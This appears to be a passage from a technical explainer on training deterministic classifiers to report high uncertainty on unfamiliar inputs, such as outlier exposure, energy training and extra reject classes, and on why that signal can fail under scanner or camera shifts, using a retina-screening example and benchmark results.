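# Training deterministic models to signal high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and why the signal fails when conditions change

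## The task and the terms needed to follow it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as an image or a text, to one class on a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Once trained, they return a class for any input, even one unrelated to those examples. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to give, with each answer, a number showing how far a user can rely on it. One approach trains the network to report low confidence on inputs unrelated to its task, in the hope that it will also do so for other unrelated inputs later. This works well on research benchmarks but is less dependable when the task stays the same and the conditions change. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanner, the answers can get worse while the reported confidence stays high.

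### A retina classifier and two hospitals

Suppose engineers at hospital A train a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network sorts the photographs into two classes: sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, and everything milder. Hospital B then adopts the network, and hospital B has another make of camera. (A classifier of tissue slides would do as well, with a different stain in place of the different camera.)

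*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) sets up nearly this situation with real data. The training set holds 35,126 images from the United States. The test set for the new site holds 2,929 images from India, taken from different patients with different equipment. These images are noisier and have visible artifacts. Medical experts graded both sets on the same scale from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The benchmark classes grades 2 and above as "sight-threatening" because, under international guidelines, patients with these grades are referred to an ophthalmologist.

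In the benchmark, each image receives a prediction and an *uncertainty score*, a single number that software compares with a threshold. A doctor looks at the image if its score is above the threshold; otherwise the diagnosis goes through without review. This system works at hospital B only if the images the network gets wrong are the ones that score above the threshold.

### From an image to two probabilities

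The network passes the pixel values of a photograph through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the two logits $z_1$ and $z_2$ into probabilities:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

The denominator of both fractions is the sum of the two numerators, so the fractions add up to one whatever the photograph shows. Logits of 2 for disease and −1 for no disease give probabilities of 95% and 5%. Logits of −8 and −11 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. Softmax therefore discards the fact that both logits are very low, which might have indicated that the photograph fits neither class. Some detection methods do read the logits directly.

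*Softmax confidence* is the larger of the two probabilities. In a two-class network it cannot fall below 50%, and 50% already means that the two labels look equally good. Many papers instead use the entropy of the probabilities as their score, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest at 50/50 and falls to zero as one probability approaches one. With two classes, both scores rank photographs in the same order of uncertainty, because entropy rises as confidence falls.

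So the network has no output for "none of these". In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes and is shown a squashed bug. It must divide a total probability of one among the ten digits. Adding an eleventh class for "none of the above" is difficult because a network learns a class from examples, and developers typically lack examples that represent everything this class could cover. Rudner and Toner also give a second reason to distrust the probabilities, which is that training optimises them for accurate labels. They acknowledge in a footnote that the usual training loss penalises confident mistakes on the training data, but this alone does not make 99.9% a more reliable figure than 95%.

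### Deterministic models and the two kinds of shift

The network at hospital A is a *deterministic model*. Its weights are fixed, and it gives the same output for the same photograph every time, in one pass, without sampling or averaging several models. Its main attraction is that it needs less computation than an ensemble. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computation to train and to run, according to the comparison of methods in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). But when the members of an ensemble disagree, that is a sign the prediction may be wrong. A deterministic model has no members to compare, so any warning has to come from the single pass, either from the probabilities or from the *features*, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its logits.

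*In-distribution data* are inputs from the same source as the training data, here hospital A with its camera and patients. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) data* are inputs from any other source. This broad definition covers every photograph from hospital B as well as a chest X-ray filed in the wrong folder. A model should handle these two cases quite differently, so researchers divide OOD data by the kind of change involved.

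In a *changed-conditions shift* the inputs look different while the correct labels stay the same. Papers call this covariate shift, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the formal version. Writing $X$ for the image and $Y$ for the correct label:

$$P_A(X) \neq P_B(X), \qquad P_A(Y \mid X) = P_B(Y \mid X)$$

The mix of images differs between the hospitals, but a given image would have the same label at either. In medicine, the usual causes are differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. In this example, the cause is Hospital B's camera. The equation applies only to the true labels, so a network trained at A may still predict them less accurately at B, and often does. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), a study of fetal ultrasound, classifiers trained at one site lost accuracy as the site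 and the scanner changed.

In an *unseen-class shift*, or semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs and receives an airplane, so neither of its possible answers is correct. The misfiled chest X-ray is the same kind of input for the retina classifier.

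Whether a condition counts as a new class depends on how the developers drew up their list of classes. An eye with a tumour and no retinopathy strictly belongs in the milder class, but a report of "no sight-threatening retinopathy", though true, would be of little use to the patient. In another ambiguous case, Band and colleagues trained networks on 33,545 images with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 images of severe or proliferative disease. The label "sight-threatening" still applies to all the test images, yet some show bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, a sign particular to the advanced stages that were missing from training.

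### Three questions for one number

Hospital B's staff may want to use a photograph's single uncertainty score to judge which of the two labels is right, whether the photograph is foreign, and whether the network's prediction is likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty *label uncertainty* and the second *OOD uncertainty*, and they argue that methods based on class probabilities fail to distinguish the two. Band and colleagues use a referral scheme to test whether uncertainty scores indicate likely errors. They rank the images by uncertainty, hand the most uncertain share to an expert, and measure how well the network does on the rest, repeating this for every possible share.

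Four invented photographs show how the answers come apart.

| Photograph | Is the choice between the labels close? | Is it foreign? | Is the prediction likely to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, damage on the border between mild and moderate | Yes | No | About as likely as not |
| Hospital B, obvious damage, which the network still picks up | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital B, obvious damage, which the network misses because of the new camera's colours | No, to a human grader | Yes | Yes |
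| Chest X-ray in the wrong folder | Neither label fits | Yes | Yes, whichever label comes out |

A score for foreignness should put both hospital B photographs and the X-ray above the threshold, and leave the borderline photograph from hospital A below it. A score for likely error should send the borderline photograph to the doctor and let the correctly read one from hospital B through. No single ranking with one threshold can do both. Researchers also disagree about whether a new camera alone should raise an alarm when the photograph is read correctly.

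Softmax confidence more or less measures how clearly an input fits one label over the others, but it is a poor measure of how unfamiliar the input is. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two. If the airplane happens to share some of the features that mark dogs, the network can report "dog" with high confidence, although the airplane looks like neither animal. Its training didn't require it to learn what cats and dogs have in common and airplanes lack. Similarly, if the retina classifier had learned to treat small bright spots as a sign of disease, specks of dust on hospital B's lens could push it towards a confident diagnosis.

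*Calibration*, which belongs with the question about errors, means agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. If the network is calibrated at hospital A, eight in ten of the photographs to which it gives an 80% probability of disease do show disease. Engineers can use labelled images from hospital A to check this and adjust the probabilities until it holds. They use no images from hospital B, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong after a shift.

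### What CSET calls "deterministic methods"

Rudner and Toner sort approaches to uncertainty into four groups: deterministic methods, ensembles, conformal prediction (which returns a range of answers with a stated chance of containing the right one) and Bayesian inference (which treats the weights as random variables). They describe deterministic methods as ones in which developers explicitly encourage the model during training to show high uncertainty on certain inputs. Developers might train the model on one dataset and then introduce a different one, here called the *outlier set*, on which it should be uncertain. According to the brief, the resulting models are very accurate on data like their training data and indicate high uncertainty on other data.

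Rudner and Toner then question how far these research results carry over to practice, because an input can be out of scope in more ways than any training can cover. A medical classifier trained to be uncertain about images with commonly known corruptions might still fail when moved to a hospital with a different type of equipment. They conclude that there is "no known way to guarantee" that the uncertainty estimates will be reliable.

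The hospital case in the brief is an illustration with no measurement behind it, and it says only that the network "may still fail". *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) supports part of it, reporting that medical classifiers that pass validation on in-distribution data often fail on new scanners. That finding, like the one from fetal ultrasound, is about whether the predicted labels are correct. Additional mistakes at hospital B take up doctors' time if the network flags them as doubtful, but they are dangerous if its uncertainty score doesn't rise. To find out which happens, someone must measure both the mistakes and the uncertainty score on the same images.

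The missing guarantee also needs reading with care, because it does not single out deterministic methods. Rudner and Toner find no guarantee for ensembles either, or for the approximations that make Bayesian inference affordable, and the guarantee of conformal prediction lapses once the data come from a new source. Their statement leaves open how often the signal fails. (Rudner is also an author of the retina benchmark and of the paper by Li and colleagues, so agreement among these three sources is weaker confirmation than it looks.)

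The brief also misdescribes a reference. It cites van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, as an example of deterministic methods, but a footnote describes it as a paper on predicting retinal disease with a table of calibration errors, and the paper contains no retinal images. The description fits the benchmark by Band and colleagues, which the brief cites elsewhere, so someone probably mixed up the two references.

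The larger mismatch is that the procedure in the brief's main text and the paper in its footnote belong to different families of methods. Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which scores an input by its distance from the centre of each class in the network's feature space. DUQ trains on the task data alone. One experiment uses a second dataset, NotMNIST, to help choose a single setting, but not to train the network. In their introduction, the researchers even doubt that training on additional data generalises.

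One family of methods is *outlier-trained*. The simplest is *outlier exposure*, which trains with the ordinary loss plus a penalty for confident predictions on the outlier set. Prior networks, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities, also learn from outliers. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the success of these networks depends on how well the chosen outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

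The other family is *distance-based* and needs no outlier set. It includes DUQ and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). According to *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty-aware machine learning, DDU fits a probability density to the features of a trained network. An input then counts as unfamiliar if its features fall where that density is low.

Both families produce deterministic models, and both can fail on photographs from hospital B's camera. Outlier training can fail because the outlier set may contain nothing that resembles a retina seen through another lens. A distance-based score fails if the network maps the new photographs to the same region of feature space as the old ones. Rudner and Toner argue that no training can cover every way of being out of scope. Their argument is about outlier training, and applying it to DUQ would require a further argument about distances.

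## Training a classifier to be uncertain on a second dataset

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave outlier exposure its name and its usual settings.

### The procedure in order

Engineers first train the classifier on the task data in the usual way. Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 100 epochs (passes through the task data) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks.

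They then continue training the same network on mixed batches. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, reuse the settings and specify 128 labelled task images and 256 unlabelled outliers per step. One epoch on CIFAR-10 therefore takes about 390 steps and 100,000 outliers. Ten epochs use about a million outliers, a little over 1% of the 80 million web images that make up the outlier set in these experiments.

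At each step the network's weights change so as to reduce this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U; f(x'))\big], \qquad H(U; f(x')) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class probability $1/K$. The left term is the standard classification loss on task images. The right term, the penalty, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier. It is smallest, at $\ln K$, when the output is uniform, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The outliers need no labels because they all have the same target.

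The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the classification loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and chose these values so that classification accuracy hardly changed. They fine-tuned most of their image models for 10 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate for CIFAR-10 training. They fine-tuned a classifier of 365 kinds of scene for 5 epochs and the text classifiers for 2. If some classes are much more common than others, the target can be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution. This would apply to a retina classifier if most of hospital A's patients had mild disease or none. Hendrycks and colleagues found the uniform target good enough on their own datasets.

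The penalty is older than its name. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed a "confidence loss" that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the uniform distribution and the output. This divergence equals the cross-entropy above minus $\ln K$. Because $\ln K$ is constant, the two penalties have the same gradient and train the network identically.

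The two teams differ in where their outliers come from and how they chose the weight. Lee and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and picked the one that worked best on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this tunes the classifier to the same kind of outlier it is tested on. A hospital, for example, has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive next year. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their own weights using stand-ins, such as random noise, images cut into 16 shuffled squares and images with inverted colours, and kept the test outliers out of both training and tuning.

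### One step with numbers

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives an image from the outlier set and outputs the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.90 + \ln 0.07 + \ln 0.03) \approx 2.09,$$

against a minimum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. To reduce it, training needs the gradient, which shows how the penalty changes as each logit changes. For this loss the gradient is the output minus one third, or about (0.57, −0.26, −0.30). With the weight of 0.5 it becomes (0.28, −0.13, −0.15).

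Training moves against the gradient, so the logit of the favoured class falls and the other two rise. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the new output would be about (0.86, 0.10, 0.04) and the cross-entropy would drop to 1.86. The gradient is largest when the network puts nearly all the probability on one class, and it shrinks to zero as the output becomes uniform.

In a real network the step changes the weights, which also process the task images. Suppose a task image from the first class gets the same output of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). Its gradient is the output minus the correct label, (−0.10, 0.07, 0.03), which pushes the first logit up. If the network computed the same features for this image and the outlier, the two pushes would oppose each other and the network would settle on a compromise. Both terms can be small only if the network computes different features for task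 images and outliers. Any consistent difference between the two datasets is enough, whether in the objects pictured or only in the sharpness of the images. The network's output on an image that resembles neither dataset therefore depends on which differences it learned.

The penalty can also be applied from the start of training. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 34.9% of familiar images, compared with 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.2% after training from scratch on mixed batches. Training from scratch also gave the lowest classification error, 4.3%, against 5.3% with fine-tuning and 5.2% for the ordinary classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for their main experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. In the experiments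 by Liu and colleagues, an epoch of fine-tuning took 34 seconds on one graphics processor, so an engineer can add the signal to an existing CIFAR-10 classifier in about six minutes.

### Reading off the score

The second dataset is no longer needed once the network is in use. The simplest uncertainty score is softmax confidence, and the system raises an alarm when this falls below a threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues got better results when they used the training penalty as the score, so that a cross-entropy close to its minimum flags the input as unfamiliar. This score can disagree with softmax confidence when there are more than two classes. An output of (0.499, 0.499, 0.002) has low softmax confidence, but its cross-entropy is about 2.54, higher than in the worked example, because the network gives the third class almost no probability. An image that could be a cat or a dog but is clearly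 not a truck therefore looks uncertain by softmax confidence and familiar by cross-entropy. Using cross-entropy partly remedies the confusion between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty and requires nothing extra.

The gain tends to be larger with many classes. At a threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 9.5% to 9.0% on a task with ten classes and from 14.0% to 7.5% on one with 200. With two classes, both scores produce the same ranking, so the retina classifier would gain nothing.

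### An extra class for everything else

A developer could also give the network one more output, labelled "other", and train it on the outliers as an ordinary class. Rudner and Toner say that developers lack examples for such a class, and the outlier set supplies some of them. No outlier set covers every kind of unfamiliar input, but outlier exposure has the same limitation.

The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy over $K+1$ classes. If the model gives an outlier the probabilities (0.88, 0.07, 0.03, 0.02), with "other" last, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.88, 0.07, 0.03, −0.98). Training raises the "other" logit and lowers the rest. The loss doesn't require the three known classes to be equally likely.

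*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this matters. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but only one side of the coin has a national design. The other side is the same in every country, so a good classifier shown that side should give every country the same probability. Outlier exposure with poker chips as the outlier set trains the network to give the same uniform output for a chip. The output then can't distinguish a familiar object whose country can't be determined from an unfamiliar object. A network with an extra "other" class can distinguish them by giving the chip a high "other" probability and the coin a low one. This is a thought experiment, but the borderline retina photograph from hospital A is a milder version of the same problem.

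A developer who adds an extra class must also choose a score, and the obvious choice is the probability of "other". Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the largest probability among the known classes, which is low if the image looks like the outliers or if no known class fits it well. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with nine million varied photographs as outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With the "other" probability as the score, the classifier wrongly accepted 2% of photographs of house numbers as familiar, compared with 8% for the largest known-class probability. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 different classes, the rates were 72% and 55%. The "other" output depends heavily on the outlier set, so a score that also uses the known classes is safer when later outliers may look different.

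### Energy training

Outlier exposure changes the probabilities, which discard the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues build their score on that level. They define the *energy* of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T},$$

where $z_k$ are the logits and $T$ is a temperature, a number that divides the logits and that they simply set to 1. The sum depends mostly on the largest logit, so high logits give low energy. In the earlier example of two pairs of logits with equal probabilities, 2 and −1 have an energy of about −2.05, and −8 and −11 an energy of about 7.95. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of task images, and Liu and colleagues treat high energy as a sign that an input is foreign.

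The score works on a classifier that has never seen an outlier. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a familiar image a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Energy training then widens the gap by fine-tuning on an outlier set. It adds the following penalty to the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

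The penalty is zero for a task image whose energy is below the margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and for an outlier whose energy is above the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. The best values on CIFAR-10 were −23 and −5. (The paper's section on training details swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but its appendix lists them correctly.) With these margins, the familiar image at −11.19 is 11.81 too high and has a penalty of about 139, while an outlier at −7.11 is only 2.11 too low and has a penalty of about 4.5. At the start, most of the penalty therefore falls on the task images, which outlier exposure does not penalize.

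Energy training also affects the logits differently from outlier exposure. Take the three-class output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) again, with the outlier's energy 2 below its margin. The weighted gradient is about (0.36, 0.03, 0.01), so all three logits fall. Under outlier exposure the gradient always sums to zero, and here one logit falls while the others rise. Energy training can therefore use the overall level of the logits to mark an image as foreign, leaving the differences between them free to express which label fits best. It requires tuning two margins in addition to the weight. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies, which was simpler, but the energies did not settle and training was less stable.

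Energy training did better in their experiments. With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, it accepted 3.3% of foreign images on CIFAR-10, against 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.6% and 58.1%. Both methods used the same outliers, number of epochs and batch sizes. However, the team fine-tuned each model only once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

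### Does the choice of loss matter?

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether such differences come from the losses or from how people train with them. They compared outlier exposure, the extra class, and a third design, a classifier with one additional output that learns only to tell task images from outliers, independently of the class probabilities. They trained each for 100 epochs with the same network, outliers, schedule and image augmentation.

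The table gives their averages over seven sets of foreign images for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. "Missed" is the percentage of foreign images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: missed | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: missed | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax confidence | 53.0 | 95.2 | 67.6 | 77.2 |
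| Outlier exposure, softmax confidence | 15.2 | 95.1 | 35.0 | 77.2 |
| Extra class, "other" probability | 18.8 | 95.2 | 31.1 | 77.6 |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 16.5 | 95.2 | 33.3 | 77.6 |
| Additional task-or-outlier output, combined with class probabilities | 16.0 | 95.3 | 33.0 | 77.4 |
| Energy training (fine-tuned for 10 epochs) | 18.6 | 94.1 | 35.9 | 73.5 |

Using an outlier set makes a large difference, while the choice of loss makes a small one. Outlier exposure does better than the extra class on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. Averaged over five combinations of task and outlier set, outlier exposure missed 19.5% and the extra class missed between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind perform similarly when trained in the same way, and support this with a theorem about what each loss estimates.

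The experiment is weaker evidence about energy training than the conclusion suggests. Energy training had only 10 epochs of fine-tuning, while its competitors had 100 epochs with outliers from the start, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that training from scratch helps. The average over five combinations also excludes energy training. The table shows that outlier exposure can match energy training when outlier exposure has a full training run, but it does not refute the advantage that Liu and colleagues measured for energy training when both methods had 10 epochs. In the table, energy training also loses almost four points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a loss of about half a point with other outliers.

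The evidence on the extra class also conflicts. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a classifier with a reject class was less competitive than one with only the ordinary classes, even with outlier exposure, but they gave no figures. The matched comparison is the better evidence, and it showed no general disadvantage.

Training a single network both to classify images and to distinguish task images from outliers seems to matter more than the form of the penalty. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate network for each job and combined their outputs, the share of missed images rose from 16% to 21% on CIFAR-10 and from 33% to 42% on CIFAR-100.

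For a developer who doesn't know what outliers to expect, they recommend either the extra class, scored by the largest known-class probability, or the additional output, combined with the class probabilities in the corresponding way. They prefer these to outlier exposure mainly because of the coin example. Outlier exposure still has practical advantages. It leaves the network's outputs as they are, needs only one new setting, and works with software that already reads softmax confidence.

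### Replacing the uniform target

More recent work keeps the outlier set and changes the target. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that a uniform target throws away useful information. If a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and the outlier is a school bus, the bus has more in common with a truck than with a cat, but outlier exposure trains the network to assign all three labels equal probability. In their illustration, the trained network placed school buses closer to cats than to trucks. They call this "over-softening".

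Adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE) derives the target from the network's own output. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ above 1 and applies softmax, which flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. With a temperature of 4, the output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) gives a target of about (0.51, 0.27, 0.22). If this target stays fixed during the step, the unweighted gradient is about (0.39, −0.20, −0.19), roughly two thirds as large as the gradient from a uniform target. Training also adjusts the temperature, between 1 and 10, using another penalty that pulls the flattened output towards uniform. The temperature is not used after training.

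AOE slows the flattening but does not stop it, because the target is always flatter than the current output unless that output is already uniform. Wan and colleagues' theoretical argument also has a gap. They derive an upper bound on the difference between average confidence on familiar and foreign images, and show that excessive flattening lowers this bound. But a higher bound does not guarantee a larger difference in a trained network.

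The evidence for AOE is therefore mainly experimental. Wan and colleagues trained every method for 100 epochs and repeated the runs from different random starts. They tested on images from unseen classes, with "near" images resembling the task images more closely than "far" ones. The shares of missed images below are for a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, with the weights and the temperature learned together.

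| Task and test images | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.2 | 33.1 |

For far images on CIFAR-100, the abstract reports a gain of 9.1 points where the table has 8.7, because the abstract uses the better of two training variants for each figure. The other variant updates the temperature and the weights in turn. Most of the gains are between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The gain on far images for CIFAR-100 is much larger, and results there also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points for outlier exposure and 2.3 for AOE.

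Simply fixing the temperature at 4.5 throughout achieves part of the same effect. The average on far images for CIFAR-100 was 46.3%, almost the same as with a learned temperature, but the standard deviation rose to 9.6 points. Learning the temperature seems to make this result more repeatable but not much better on average. Wan and colleagues also added AOE to three other variants of outlier exposure, which alter the outlier images themselves, for example by blending them with task images. AOE reduced the share of missed images in every comparison.

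## Choosing the second dataset

The choice of outlier set makes a large difference, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the choice of loss makes little difference when the rest of the training is the same. In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues tried the same penalty with several kinds of outliers. Training with some of them helped the network flag foreign images it had never seen, while training with others had almost no effect.

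### Noise, generated images and real photographs

The easiest outliers to make are damaged copies of the task images. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding random noise to training images, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues had designed this GAN to produce images near the boundaries between classes, and reported that it could be a better source of outliers than a real dataset such as SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of foreign images, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 32.3% of familiar ones. Training with GAN images raised this to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained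 network on real web photographs lowered it to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%.

The GAN images did help, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. The test was also harder than in the original paper, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the network to each test dataset. The 11.8% comes from a network trained on both kinds of outlier, but the drop occurred only when the real photographs were included.

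### Size and variety

To measure the effect of variety, Hendrycks and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that concern foreign images, and recall is the share of foreign images that set off an alarm. AUPR is the average precision as the threshold moves and recall goes from zero to one:

$$\text{AUPR} = \int_0^1 P(r)\,dr$$

Here $P(r)$ is the precision at the threshold that gives recall $r$. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common foreign images are. The tests had one foreign image for every five familiar ones, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

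CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with 10, 30 and 50 classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers reached an average AUPR of 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3%, so going from 30 to 50 classes barely helped. In the main experiments, an ordinary classifier reached 59.2% and one trained with web photographs reached 90.5%, so ten classes seem to give more than half of that improvement.

These figures alone don't show whether variety or size matters more. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so ten classes supply at most 5,000 outliers and fifty supply up to 25,000. Two other results suggest that variety matters more. Cutting the set of web photographs to 50,000 hardly affected detection, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier.

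The outliers used in training need not resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network will meet later. When a house-number classifier was trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, the share of familiar images it wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set to catch 95% of emojis. For a film-review classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues used Project Gutenberg books as outliers instead of Wikipedia text, and the average AUROC rose only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

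This generalisation has limits. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet photographs. Detection improved on most test sets with unseen classes but not on MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits. The features that distinguish one outlier dataset from the task's data may not distinguish another. In *GAFD-CC*, Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite this bias towards the outliers seen in training as a reason to prefer methods that need no retraining.

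### Shortcuts

Even a large and varied set of real images can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose every outlier has a trivial property that no task image has, such as a lower resolution. A network that checks only this property can give a uniform output when it is present and classify as usual when it is absent. The total loss is then

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \ln K,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The penalty is already at its minimum, so a network that recognises unfamiliar content would gain nothing over this one, and further training has no reason to correct it. A foreign input without the property gets the same treatment as a task image and may receive a confident label. Such a cue is a *shortcut*.

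Hendrycks and colleagues ran into the problem with text. Detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the outliers to look more like the task data, and they suspect that the network otherwise learns easy cues to a text's source. For one language model, they converted the outliers to lowercase and removed characters that never occur in its training text. Otherwise, a single capital letter could have identified a text as an outlier. The web images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so for larger photographs they took outliers from ImageNet instead.

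Suppose hospital A's classifier reads stained tissue slides instead of retinas, and its training outliers are web photographs. Common stains turn tissue pink and purple, while many web photographs contain blue sky and green grass, so colour alone nearly separates the two sets. The network can meet the training goal by learning to recognise web photographs. A slide with an unfamiliar tumour or a different stain does not look like a web photograph, so the network might not signal high uncertainty. Testing the classifier on more web photographs would give an excellent score but would not reveal this fault.

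This is a thought experiment, and the outcome is not inevitable. The house-number classifier also got better at flagging letters from street signs, which look far more like digits than like the outliers it was trained on. But that was an easy case, because the ordinary classifier's false alarm rate in that test was already only 6.4%.

### Outliers close to the task

One remedy is to choose outliers that look like the task data, so that fewer trivial cues remain. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generated such images with a GAN, adding two terms to its training. One term keeps the generated images visually close to real training images, as measured by another network's features. The other favours images on which an ensemble's members disagree about the label. The resulting images contain patches of known classes in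 an odd order but show no recognisable object.

They then trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with different outlier sets and tested them on Tiny ImageNet, which none of the networks had seen. The table gives the AUROC for two network designs.

| Outlier set | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Generated near images | 84.4 | 85.6 |

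The generated images did best with both designs and cost less than one point of classification accuracy. The table in the paper gives no spread between runs, so the smaller gaps may be chance. (The first ResNet-50 figure is also identical, to two decimals, to the accuracy listed beside it, which may be a copying error.)

This result need not contradict the earlier failure of GAN images. The real alternatives here were house numbers and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found CIFAR-10 too narrow for this task. Mukhoti and colleagues did not include a broad collection of real photographs in the comparison, so the advice to use one still stands.

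Concentrating on near outliers also has a drawback. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the most difficult outliers more weight, the network got better at detecting the hardest test images but slightly worse at detecting noise. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions that matter for near outliers, and that having to accommodate many kinds of outlier can make a classifier less accurate on its own task.

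Damaged copies of task images may be worth reconsidering as the second dataset. *Know Your Space* (2022), a study of medical images, used severely corrupted training images that varied much more than copies with added noise. These corrupted images worked consistently better than outliers synthesised in feature space, especially for recognising images from a different imaging modality.

### Outliers made in feature space

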